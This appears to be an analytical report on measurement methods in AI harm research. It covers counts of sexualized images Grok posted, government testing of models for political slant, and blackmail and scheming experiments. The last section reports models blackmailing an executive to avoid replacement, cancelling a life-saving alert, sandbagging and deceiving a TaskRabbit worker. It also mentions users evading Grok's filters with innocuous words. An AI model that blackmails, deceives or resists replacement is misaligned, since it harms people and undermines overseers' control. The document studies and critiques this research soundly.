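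Both samples are so large that chance barely affects the totals, so the difference in sample size doesn't explain the gap. It matters more that the Times counted only women, while CCDH also counted men and children. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined about 20,000 @Grok images from December 25 to January 1. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people looked like women. If the same proportion held in CCDH's sample, about 2.4 million of its 3 million images would show women, which would account for roughly half of the gap.

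The rest probably comes from differences in what counted as sexual and from the Times's decision to report a minimum. CCDH's definition covers any photorealistic image of a person in a swimsuit, which a model used to detect sexual content might not flag. CCDH's two extra days matter little, since they added only about 200,000 images. The two results are therefore compatible, but quoting a single rate requires choosing a definition first.

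### Chance and mistaken labels

Sampling error is negligible for the total number of sexualized images, giving a range of about 2.97 to 3.03 million. It matters more for the images of children. A count of 101 has a 95% interval of about 82 to 123, and multiplying that interval by 231 gives roughly 19,000 to 28,400 images.

Many of the images came in clusters. Some 8,500 users requested the 20,000 images that Bouchaud collected, and several of the worst examples were replies to one teenager's post. This doesn't widen CCDH's interval, because CCDH sampled individual images at random and was estimating how many @Grok had already posted. Clustering would matter for a forecast of the next month, because it reduces the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent images that would provide the same amount of information.

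All of these intervals assume that every label is right. CCDH's tool was an automated judge, a model that decides whether an output belongs to the forbidden category. Such a judge will wrongly flag some images and miss others. Suppose that it catches a share s of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of everything else. If the true rate is r, then

flagged share = s·r + f·(1 − r),

and therefore

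r = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

Even with a false-positive rate f of only 0.2%, the judge would wrongly flag about 40 of the 20,000 images, because nearly all of them do not show sexualized children. Only about 61 of the 101 flagged images would then be real cases, and the estimate would fall from 23,000 to about 14,000, well below the bottom of the sampling interval. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, mistakes alone could account for almost all of the 101. Missed cases would instead make the estimate too low. If the judge never flagged an image wrongly but caught only 70% of the real cases, the true total would be about 33,000.

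The estimate of 3 million is much less sensitive to such errors. If the judge were wrong 5% of the time in each direction, the estimate would change only to about 3.1 million. False positives are few compared with real cases when a category is common, but can outnumber them when it is rare.

### Checking the judge

To correct for a judge's mistakes, people have to check some of the images it flagged and some of those it did not. Suppose reviewers examine all 101 flagged images and confirm 80. They also examine a random 2,000 of the 19,899 unflagged images and find 2 real cases, which implies about 20 among all the unflagged images. The corrected count is about 100, almost the same as the original 101, although about a fifth of the flags were wrong.

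However, finding 2 cases in 2,000 is compatible with about 5 to 72 missed cases in the whole group, so the corrected total on X could be anywhere from roughly 20,000 to 35,000, even before allowing for sampling error. Checking the flags takes an afternoon, but measuring the misses precisely requires people to look through many thousands of irrelevant images. They can save some of that work by checking more of the images the judge scored as borderline and weighting the results accordingly.

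Descriptions of CCDH's checking vary. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) mentions AI-assisted classification and manual review. A CCDH spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed". If people examined every image flagged as showing a child, they will have removed most of the obvious false positives, leaving mainly missed cases and wrong guesses about age. If they only spot-checked the sample as a whole, the calculation with 40 wrong flags remains a serious objection.

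In AI Forensics' checks, Bouchaud examined 100 images by hand and reported that they confirmed the judge's overall shares. A sample of that size can confirm a share near 53% to within about ten percentage points, but it is almost useless for checking a category that makes up 0.5% of images, because it will usually include one such image or none.

To look for images of children, Bouchaud therefore went through the roughly 400 images (2% of the collection) that the judge, a Google Gemini model, had labeled as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Thirty of them showed young women or girls in minimal attire. Many of the other 370 or so may have shown fully clothed minors, so they were not necessarily labeling mistakes.

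AI Forensics' 30 in 20,000 is 0.15%, less than a third of CCDH's rate. Applied to 4.6 million images, that rate gives about 6,900. It does not refute CCDH's higher rate, because AI Forensics' collection mostly predates the surge and was not a random sample, and the 30 included only women and girls. But the comparison suggests that the evidence better supports an estimate in the thousands or tens of thousands than the specific figure of 23,000.

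The estimate also depends on when the images are collected. According to Gilmour, only 29 of CCDH's 101 images of children were still publicly accessible in posts on X by January 15. A researcher who started collecting that day might have estimated a total of about 6,700 instead of 23,000.

Others may find it hard to repeat the count. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research on such images by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. Musk also sued CCDH in 2023 over data it collected from X for a study of hate speech. Conger and colleagues note that a court dismissed the suit and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

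### Sexualized, nonconsensual and illegal

CCDH counted sexualized images, but later accounts have often described them in more serious terms. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, gives the total as around 3 million "non-consensual" images. Engadget points out that CCDH did not consider the prompts, so its estimate doesn't separate edited photographs of real people from images Grok generated from text alone. Some users may also have edited pictures of themselves. Most of the images may well have been nonconsensual, but CCDH did not measure consent.

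Narrower definitions can produce very different figures. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, made a "conservative" estimate of about one nonconsensual sexualized image per minute on December 31. CCDH's total averages 190 sexualized images per minute. Copyleaks looked for a narrower category, only among the images it happened to observe, at the very start of the surge.

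The legal category for images of children is narrower still. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure is an estimate that could be too high or too low, so it shouldn't be presented as a minimum. Vergnolle also assumes that every sexualized image of an apparent child meets the legal definition, although CCDH's category includes pictures of children in swimwear. Some of those pictures would be illegal in some countries, but somebody trained in the relevant law would have to classify them to establish how many.

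The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that analysts at the British charity found sexualized images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum and judged them criminal under British law. Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) adds that, as of January 8, the foundation had found nothing comparable from Grok on X.

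The foundation has strong evidence that its images are illegal but weaker evidence that Grok made them, because it relies partly on forum users' boasts that they had used Grok. CCDH's images certainly came from Grok, since @Grok posted them, but it is unclear whether they are illegal. A single image shown to be both illegal and made by Grok would prove a breach of a total ban.

### The missing refusals

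A violation rate needs a defined set of inputs, but CCDH sampled outputs. The 65% is a share of the images that @Grok posted, so it leaves out requests the system refused. We can't tell from this figure whether the system had no safeguards or had safeguards that stopped most abusive requests. If 65% of requests were for sexualized images and the system refused none, 65% of its posts would be sexualized, but the share would be almost the same if 95% of requests were for such images and the system refused nine out of ten of them.

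Researchers could close this gap by sampling requests to @Grok in public threads. *Grok'd*, a rapid analysis by the research organization CIR, examined 1,625 requests for abusive images and found that 72% concerned women, and that 98% of those were sexualized. Matching each request to @Grok's reply would let researchers estimate how often the system complied with abusive requests. They could make a broader estimate from the 50,000 mentions of @Grok that Bouchaud collected, at least a quarter of which were requests for images.

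On January 8, xAI limited image generation through @Grok to paying users and began blocking requests for sexualized images of identifiable people. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada cites AI Forensics' finding that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from more than half to close to 10% by January 13 or 14. The loss of non-paying users may explain some of the fall, and public outrage may have deterred other users. But xAI made both changes itself, within days, so the fall is some indirect evidence that the earlier rate was not entirely up to users.

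### Model, product and company

X Corp., which runs the social network, and xAI told the Canadian regulator that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. They also said that "adversarial users" had circumvented the safeguards by using innocuous words such as "paint" and "floss". Bouchaud found that Grok had complied with plainly worded requests to put people, including teenagers, in bikinis. Those examples show that users could sometimes get such images without circumventing the safeguards, but they don't show how often.

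The companies' argument has some merit as an objection to a finding about the model, because CCDH's figures reflect the combined effects of the trained network, the filters around it and the choices of millions of people. A rival's model might have produced similar images for the same users. To show that this model is more likely to comply than others, a tester would have to send the same requests to several models, with and without their filters.

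This objection is much weaker against a finding about the product. The requests came from @Grok's actual users, and the account published the results on a large social network. A regulator concerned with what the public encounters would want to measure the model, product and users together. However, the count covers only one part of the product, because images from the standalone app and website are private by default. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way to estimate how many harmful images the standalone service had produced.

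The documents are better evidence than the images that the company failed in its duties. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI did not examine @Grok separately in its privacy assessment and rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) as a "low" risk. The companies started their crisis protocol on December 28 but took more than ten days to introduce technical restrictions. Vergnolle reports that X did not mention Grok in its three annual risk reports under European law, and that it called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item" in one of them. Here, the counts mainly show how badly those assessments underestimated the problem.

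### What regulators and courts have done with the counts

On June 11, 2026, Canada's Privacy Commissioner formally found that the companies had used people's personal information without valid consent. The report cites the estimates from CCDH, the Times and AI Forensics but takes no position on the "precise volume" of illegal or nonconsensual images. It concludes that such images were present, because public data indicated this and the companies did not deny it. Their presence was enough for the finding, since the law protects each person individually.

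The Commissioner also found the safeguards inadequate, and for this finding the report does rely on scale, citing the millions of images that others had reported. Relying on an estimate after declining to endorse it is a little awkward, but the conclusion would probably hold even if the estimate were far too high. A tenth of CCDH's total would still be 300,000 sexualized images in 11 days.

The companies offered little to replace the outside estimates. X Corp. said it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, which counts only successful complaints in one country. It also said its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but the Commissioner noted that it was unclear what total had been halved. When the party with the best records gives such incomplete figures, a regulator has good reason to use an outside estimate until a better one is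 available.

The European Commission has been investigating X over Grok since January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. As of December 3, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week. The Commission does not need an exact count of sexualized images, because the main questions are whether X should have assessed Grok and whether its precautions matched the danger. In a separate investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's remedies in that case in July. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, also opened an investigation of X in January.

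In the United States, individual victims have sued over images of themselves, which does not require estimating the total number of images. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that the states accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and deliberately weakening Grok's safeguards to attract users. Internal documents and public statements will probably be the most important evidence for the states' claims.

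Virginia also alleges that the company "inundated" its platforms with child sexual abuse material. To prove that from CCDH's sample, the state would need to have the 101 images classified under the relevant law. SpaceX replied that offenders had worked hard to get around its protections and that it had tightened them promptly. According to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), the company put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing filing.

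The Canadian regulator also recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that its safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to annual independent audits that would include statistics on how effective the safeguards are. Another count of published images would be a poor basis for such an audit, because a low number could mean either better safeguards or fewer abusive requests. The auditors will need to send Grok a fixed set of requests and record how often it complies, and the result will depend on which requests they choose.

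## Political slant in models bought by the US government: choosing the prompts

Since October 2026, a standard clause in many US government contracts has let the government test the language models it buys for "unsolicited ideological content", using prompts that it chooses. Such a test avoids one weakness of the Grok counts, because the tester knows every prompt and sees every refusal. However, the tester can also strongly influence the result through the choice of prompts.

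### From a ban on slant to a right to test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. The order bases its case on examples in which one model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, and another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people. It mostly leaves the private market alone, on the grounds that the government should hesitate to regulate models there but should not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology.

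*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for federal agencies. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending. The memo repeats the order's two principles. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". It also forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

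A test of outputs can show that a model leans to one side, but not that anyone intended it to. A model may lean because of the text it learned from or the preferences of the people who rated its answers. Proof of intent would have to come from the developer's training instructions, system prompts and internal messages. The choice of prompts also matters because the rule makes an exception for judgments the user asks for. If a user requests an essay against gun control, a one-sided essay complies with the rule, but the same essay in reply to "Tell me about gun control" may not.

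The memo relies mainly on paperwork. Every vendor must supply its usage policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guidance for users, and a way to report biased outputs. For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask for the vendor's bias tests and their methods, and Vought gives "prompt pairs" on political topics as an example. An agency can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct an identified violation. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

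The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, went further and proposed to test the models itself. The March draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government run automated tests at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". The government would not have had to give vendors access to the test data or methods, and could have chosen whether to share the results. Vendors would have had to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the two principles, and the draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma.

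In June, GSA published a second draft. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new draft removed this example but also the words "commercial efforts", so vendors had to ensure compliance rather than just make efforts to comply. The government would have had to reveal its benchmarks only when it cited bias as the reason for acting against a vendor.

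The final version took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, which GSA can apply before completing formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA dropped the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and nearly every mention of the two principles. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. The government may still run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and anything else it chooses. It may also suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension until the vendor had dealt with performance problems.

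GSA has therefore kept the test for slant but removed the duty it was meant to enforce. The remaining duty, to make "reasonable efforts", concerns what the vendor did, so a failed test is weak evidence that the vendor broke it. But the government can suspend a model without any finding. Agencies also remain bound by the executive order and Vought's memo. For example, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) directs contracting officers to put a clause on the two principles in every applicable contract.

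### No sample size and no pass mark

Neither the executive order nor Vought's memo specifies how many prompts a test needs, how many slanted answers are too many, or what a model's score should be compared with. GSA's March draft doesn't either, and neither Will's account of the final clause nor the one in Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) mentions any such criteria. The Department of Energy asks for minimum accuracy and performance thresholds but leaves the numbers to each solicitation.

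The rules do give the vendor some chance to respond. The executive order gives a vendor "a reasonable period to cure" before it has to pay the costs of removing its model. The June draft required written notice and a chance to cure before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, objected that the draft set no minimum time for this. A more basic problem is that a cure period lets the vendor fix an alleged fault but doesn't necessarily let it argue that the test was wrong.

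The government has a good reason to keep its prompts secret, because a developer who knows them can train a model to pass them without changing how it answers others. The association accepts this reason, but asked for a fixed, high-level description of the benchmarks when the parties sign the contract. Keeping the prompts secret doesn't justify hiding the method, since an agency could publish the topics, the proportion of prompts on each, the scoring guide and the pass mark without revealing the prompts. If a model failed, the vendor could receive the prompts and replies and try to reproduce the result.

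EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, and three other civil liberties groups argued that undefined terms in the June draft, such as "objectivity", gave officials wide discretion over which models complied, and that an administration could use that discretion to press developers into adopting its politics. The final clause reduces that danger but doesn't remove it. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the four groups, supports testing for bias but says that "ideological content" could mean "very different things to different people".

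Contractors, many of whom build products on models that other companies trained, had another objection. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement calls the neutrality standard "subjective, untestable" and complains that a contractor could configure everything correctly and still be liable for the underlying model's behavior. To decide who is responsible for a slant, a tester would have to run the same prompts with and without the contractor's instructions and filters.

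### Which questions, and whose

The prompts in a test are a sample, and the finding can extend only to the kind of prompts they represent. Suppose a model leans left on 30 of 200 political issues, leans right on 10 and is balanced on the other 160. An investigator who asks only about 20 of the 30 issues on which it leans left will report that it leans left every time. An investigator who picks 20 of the 200 at random will find, on average, three issues on which it leans left and one on which it leans right. Disclosing the number of attempts would have helped with the Times's examples, but it does not solve this problem, because both investigators could report every answer they received. They also have to disclose how they chose the issues.

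When the government buys a model, the natural population of prompts to sample is what its employees actually ask. Vought notes that neutrality will probably matter less than truthfulness in a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. The government is in a much better position to sample than the newspapers were with OpenAI, because GSA's drafts gave it ownership of its employees' prompts and the model's replies. It could draw a random sample of them, with safeguards for privacy, and count the slanted replies. Vought's memo instead requires agencies to let users report violations. Reports may reveal a problem, but they come from people who noticed something and objected, and agencies can't tell from them how many replies were acceptable.

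This sample may contain too few political requests to judge slant. In that case, an agency could oversample them or have people write prompts on a defined list of issues. But people who write prompts to detect bias tend to write provocative ones, so it helps to borrow the wording from real requests.

Early researchers often tested models with political questionnaires designed for people rather than with real or realistic requests. One example is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Models often declined to choose, so researchers added instructions that forced them to. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose, and that answers also depended on how they were forced and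 on small changes in wording. When the models could answer at length, their positions changed again. A score on such a questionnaire therefore reveals little about what a model would write when a user asks for help with a speech.

*IssueBench* (2025), by Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, was designed to fix this. They collected 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues from real conversations between users and chatbots. They combined every template with every issue in three versions (neutral, favorable and unfavorable), which produced about 2.49 million prompts. The neutral version shows which side a model takes when the user has not indicated one. The other two show whether it will write for either side when asked.

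The study found consistent leanings on many issues, and different companies' models leaned in very similar ways. On the subset of issues that allowed a comparison with American voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. This is much better evidence for the government's concern than the examples in the executive order. It also shows why a rule must state the standard a model is judged against. If every model leans the same way, all of them will pass a rule that forbids a model to be worse than its rivals, but all may fail a rule that demands a balanced answer on every issue. The study doesn't show that any developer intended the result, and its prompts represent people who use chatbots for writing, whose requests may differ from those of federal employees.

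### Loaded wording and paired prompts

A question's wording can pull the answer toward one side. "What are the arguments about voter ID laws?" is neutral, but "Why do politicians keep suppressing votes with ID laws?" assumes that the laws suppress votes, and a model that tends to agree with its user may answer as though they do. If all the loaded prompts in a test come from the left, such a model will look left-wing. If they come from both sides in equal numbers, the tester can distinguish a model with its own leaning from one that follows the user's. Only the first fault is partisan, and the two need different remedies.

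To test for political slant with paired prompts, the tester writes the same request twice and changes only the political side, for example "Write a persuasive essay for raising the minimum wage" and "Write a persuasive essay against raising the minimum wage". Each essay is supposed to be one-sided, so the evidence of slant is the difference between the two replies. A judge compares them and may find that one is longer, is better supported or has more caveats, or that the model refused one of the requests.

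This design removes many irrelevant influences, because both requests have the same topic, format and difficulty. But it assumes that the two sides deserve equal treatment. If one prompt asks for evidence that human activity is warming the climate and the other for evidence that it isn't, equally confident replies would violate the truth-seeking principle. So a tester has to separate disagreements about values from questions where the evidence strongly favors one answer. People with different politics will disagree about some of these classifications, so the tester should publish them and report how much the result changes without the disputed pairs.

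Evidence of slant must also show which side the model favors. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs and the judge finds 60 in which one side got a better reply. If 30 of those favor the left and 30 the right, the model is sometimes uneven but has no overall slant. If 45 favor the left and 15 the right, and the pairs are independent, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 7,000 tests of an unslanted model. The share of uneven pairs is 6% in both cases, so a report that gives only this percentage omits the direction of the slant, which is what the accuser most needs to prove.

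### What the developers measured

OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* in October 2025. The evaluation used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, five for each topic, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for five faults: presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and did worse on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal prompts affected them more than strongly charged conservative ones did.

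This is useful evidence about which conditions bring out the behavior. But the score rises whenever a reply departs from objectivity in either direction, so it doesn't measure left-wing or right-wing bias. A model that flatters both liberals and conservatives would score high without favoring either side.

OpenAI also applied the scoring to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, computer code and everything else people ask about. A rate of 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones if one response in 100 concerned politics, and 10% if only one in 1,000 did. A buyer whose employees write policy papers needs the rate among political responses. Even to support the overall figure, OpenAI would need about 30,000 randomly chosen responses with no biased ones,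 or a larger sample with a few. Its automated judge would also have to wrongly flag very few responses, as with any rare category.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published the next month, used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics in nine kinds of task, such as essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Anthropic used one of its own models to grade whether the two replies in each pair were equally helpful and thorough. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

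Anthropic had an obvious conflict of interest in testing its rivals with its own prompts and its own judge, but it released the prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat the test. It also checked its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, which agreed on 92% of the replies they both graded. Human raters agreed with one another only 85% of the time. These rates of disagreement are much larger than the three points separating the top four models. The disagreement may not change the models' order if the judge treats them all alike, but it makes the difference between 94% and 97% a poor basis for choosing a supplier. The gap between those models and Llama 4 is far too large for such disagreement to explain.

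The two companies' results can't be combined into one ranking because the companies measured different things with different prompts. All of these figures describe models from 2025, which their makers have since replaced. An agency has to run the test again to learn about the model it is buying.

### Why 10,000 answers may count as 950

A tester can easily produce many answers by running each prompt repeatedly, but answers to the same prompt resemble each other. If a model's first reply to a question about policing leans left, its next 19 probably will too, so they provide much less new information than one reply to each of 19 other questions would.

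*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Evan Miller of Anthropic, recommends calculating the uncertainty from groups of related questions instead of treating every answer as independent. On some popular benchmarks, this made the standard error more than three times as large. When all the groups are the same size, the correction reduces to a formula that survey statisticians have long used. With m prompts, k answers to each, and a within-prompt correlation ρ,

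effective sample size = m·k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ).

The correlation ρ is the share of the variation among answers that comes from differences between prompts. When ρ is 0, answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, so each answer counts as a full observation. When ρ is 1, every run of a prompt gives the same result, so repeating the prompt adds no information.

Suppose a test runs 500 prompts 20 times each, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The 10,000 answers are then equivalent to 10,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 950, independent ones. If 10% of the answers are slanted, the 95% interval is about 8.1% to 11.9%. Treating all 10,000 as independent would give an interval of 9.4% to 10.6%. A contract limit of 9% lies within the correct interval but below the narrower one, so this mistake could make an uncertain result look like a violation.

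More runs would hardly help. With 100 runs of each prompt, the 50,000 answers would be worth about 990 independent answers, and further runs could never raise that figure above 1,000, which is 500 divided by 0.5. Adding prompts would help much more. If the tester ran 2,000 prompts five times each, the same total of 10,000 answers would be worth about 3,300. The tester needs this correction to generalize to other prompts of the same kind, but not if the finding concerns only the 500 prompts themselves, for instance because the contract lists them as the acceptance test.

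Prompts on the same topic can also resemble each other. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs cover only 150 topics. If the scores of pairs on the same topic had a correlation of 0.2, the 1,350 pairs would provide about as much information as 520 independent ones. If the score is treated as a simple percentage of pairs, the difference between 97% and 95% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points with 1,350 independent pairs, and looks real. With 520, the margin is about 2.4 points and chance could explain the difference, although having both models answer the same prompts narrows the margin somewhat. The same applies to *IssueBench*. Its thousands of templates provide ample evidence for a claim about one issue, but the number of issues limits the evidence for a claim about political issues in general. With a within-issue correlation of 0.3, even millions of answers about 212 issues would provide only about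 as much information as 700 independent answers.

### One question about five presidents

In July 2025, two weeks before the executive order, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent letters to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He suggested that their chatbots might be deceiving consumers and demanded internal records about how the companies selected or suppressed answers. His evidence came from a conservative website that had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. The letters complained that three had put Trump last. Microsoft received a letter even though its Copilot had reportedly declined to give a ranking.

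The answers may well have been authentic, and anyone could have checked them by asking again, but that would have shown only how the chatbots answer this question. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, repeated answers to one prompt never provide more information than two independent answers, however many times it is run. Asking six chatbots doesn't enlarge the sample for any one of them, and their agreement is only weak evidence because models from different companies tend to lean the same way.

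The question is also a poor way to detect slant. Like the old questionnaires, it forces a choice, and no ranking of five presidents would seem neutral to both parties, because one president has to come last. To call the ranking biased, Bailey needed an independent standard for the correct order, such as a set of agreed facts about each president's record, but the letters didn't include one.

Weak evidence can justify an inquiry, but Bailey's demand for internal records was burdensome to answer, and his office could have run a better test in an afternoon. It could have asked each chatbot to compare the presidents on 50 subjects and let it decline to answer. The list would include some subjects on which Republicans usually claim the better record and some on which Democrats do. If the chatbots had ranked Trump low on the Democrats' subjects and his opponents equally low on the Republicans',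 the antisemitism ranking would have been no evidence of a partisan slant.

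## Blackmail and scheming experiments: how much of the behavior comes from the test

Ordinary users almost never give a model both a motive and an opportunity to blackmail someone, so a test for blackmail can't use real requests the way a test for political slant can. Researchers who want to know whether a model would threaten, deceive or sabotage people therefore invent a situation, including the model's job, its colleagues, a conflict and a chance to do wrong. These choices may produce much of the behavior the researchers report.

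### The blackmail study

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's June 2025 study of "agentic misalignment". The term refers to harmful actions that a model takes against the wishes of the people it works for while acting as an agent with tools such as email. *Good Models, Bad Choices* describes the setup, in which each of 16 models could read and send email at a fictional company and was instructed to promote American industrial competitiveness. Incoming messages then revealed that the company was adopting a global outlook, that it would immediately replace the model with a newer version, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, was hiding an affair. Other details discouraged milder responses. For example, the company's decision-makers were unavailable, and the model had information that writing to them would not change their minds.

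A reply counted as blackmail only if an automated judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, classified it as attempted blackmail and a text search confirmed the email address and found threatening words. All 16 models blackmailed Kyle in at least some runs. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports rates of 96% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

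The researchers also varied the scenario. When they removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. In another scenario, the models could leak confidential files to a competitor. In the most extreme one, they could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. Most did so when they faced both replacement and a conflict with the executive's agenda. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived".

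Anthropic's researchers also qualified their main result, writing that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", that real deployments usually offer better alternatives, and that they had seen no such behavior in real use. But they argued that the similar results from different companies' models were a sign of "a more fundamental risk". Every model received the same story, in which blackmail was almost the only way to succeed, so the similarity may partly reflect the story and is weaker evidence than it looks.

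### Later results

When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios, the models refused. Some blackmail runs reached their length limit before the model finished its answer, but in every one of them the model rejected blackmail in the text it had written. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in its evaluation.

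Anthropic has also revised its account of why the earlier models misbehaved. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly blame gaps in safety training, which for the Claude 4 models consisted largely of ordinary chats without tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text when it met the unfamiliar test setting, and continued the prompt as the start of a dramatic story about an AI. Two of their results support this. In a related sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI was not named Claude, though it still did so fairly often under its own name. Training a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles and stories about admirable AIs also cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

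However, a developer can lower the score without fixing the wider problem. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in three misbehavior tests, and its average misbehavior rate on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, lowered the rate by as much and improved behavior more broadly.

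Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the published blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training scenarios. A regulator who reran that test on Sonnet 4.5 would have seen an almost perfect score and missed those failures. *Narration-of-Thought* therefore calls for harder and less public scenarios.

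### The comparison with talking apes

The most influential criticism of this research came in July 2025 from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of "scheming" (the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want a model to have) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. But researchers had collected such anecdotes without counting how often apes produced meaningless combinations. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

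Summerfield and colleagues find that research on scheming similarly relies on anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind so that he would solve a test meant to keep out bots. They point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser, and that the prompts were never published.

They also object to missing or inadequate controls. In one study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), but the result is equally consistent with models following instructions. Many other studies report only that models sometimes fall short of perfect behavior, which could also result from random variation and honest mistakes.

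Researchers also rarely specify what would count as evidence of scheming and what would not. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert, then learns that another is better, and wavers between them. Nobody would be alarmed. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many frightening results have the same structure, with "shut down" and "keep working" in place of the desserts. They think words such as "pretending" and "willing" make the results sound more sinister than they are. A model that plays a harmful character convincingly has not shown that it wants to do what the character does.

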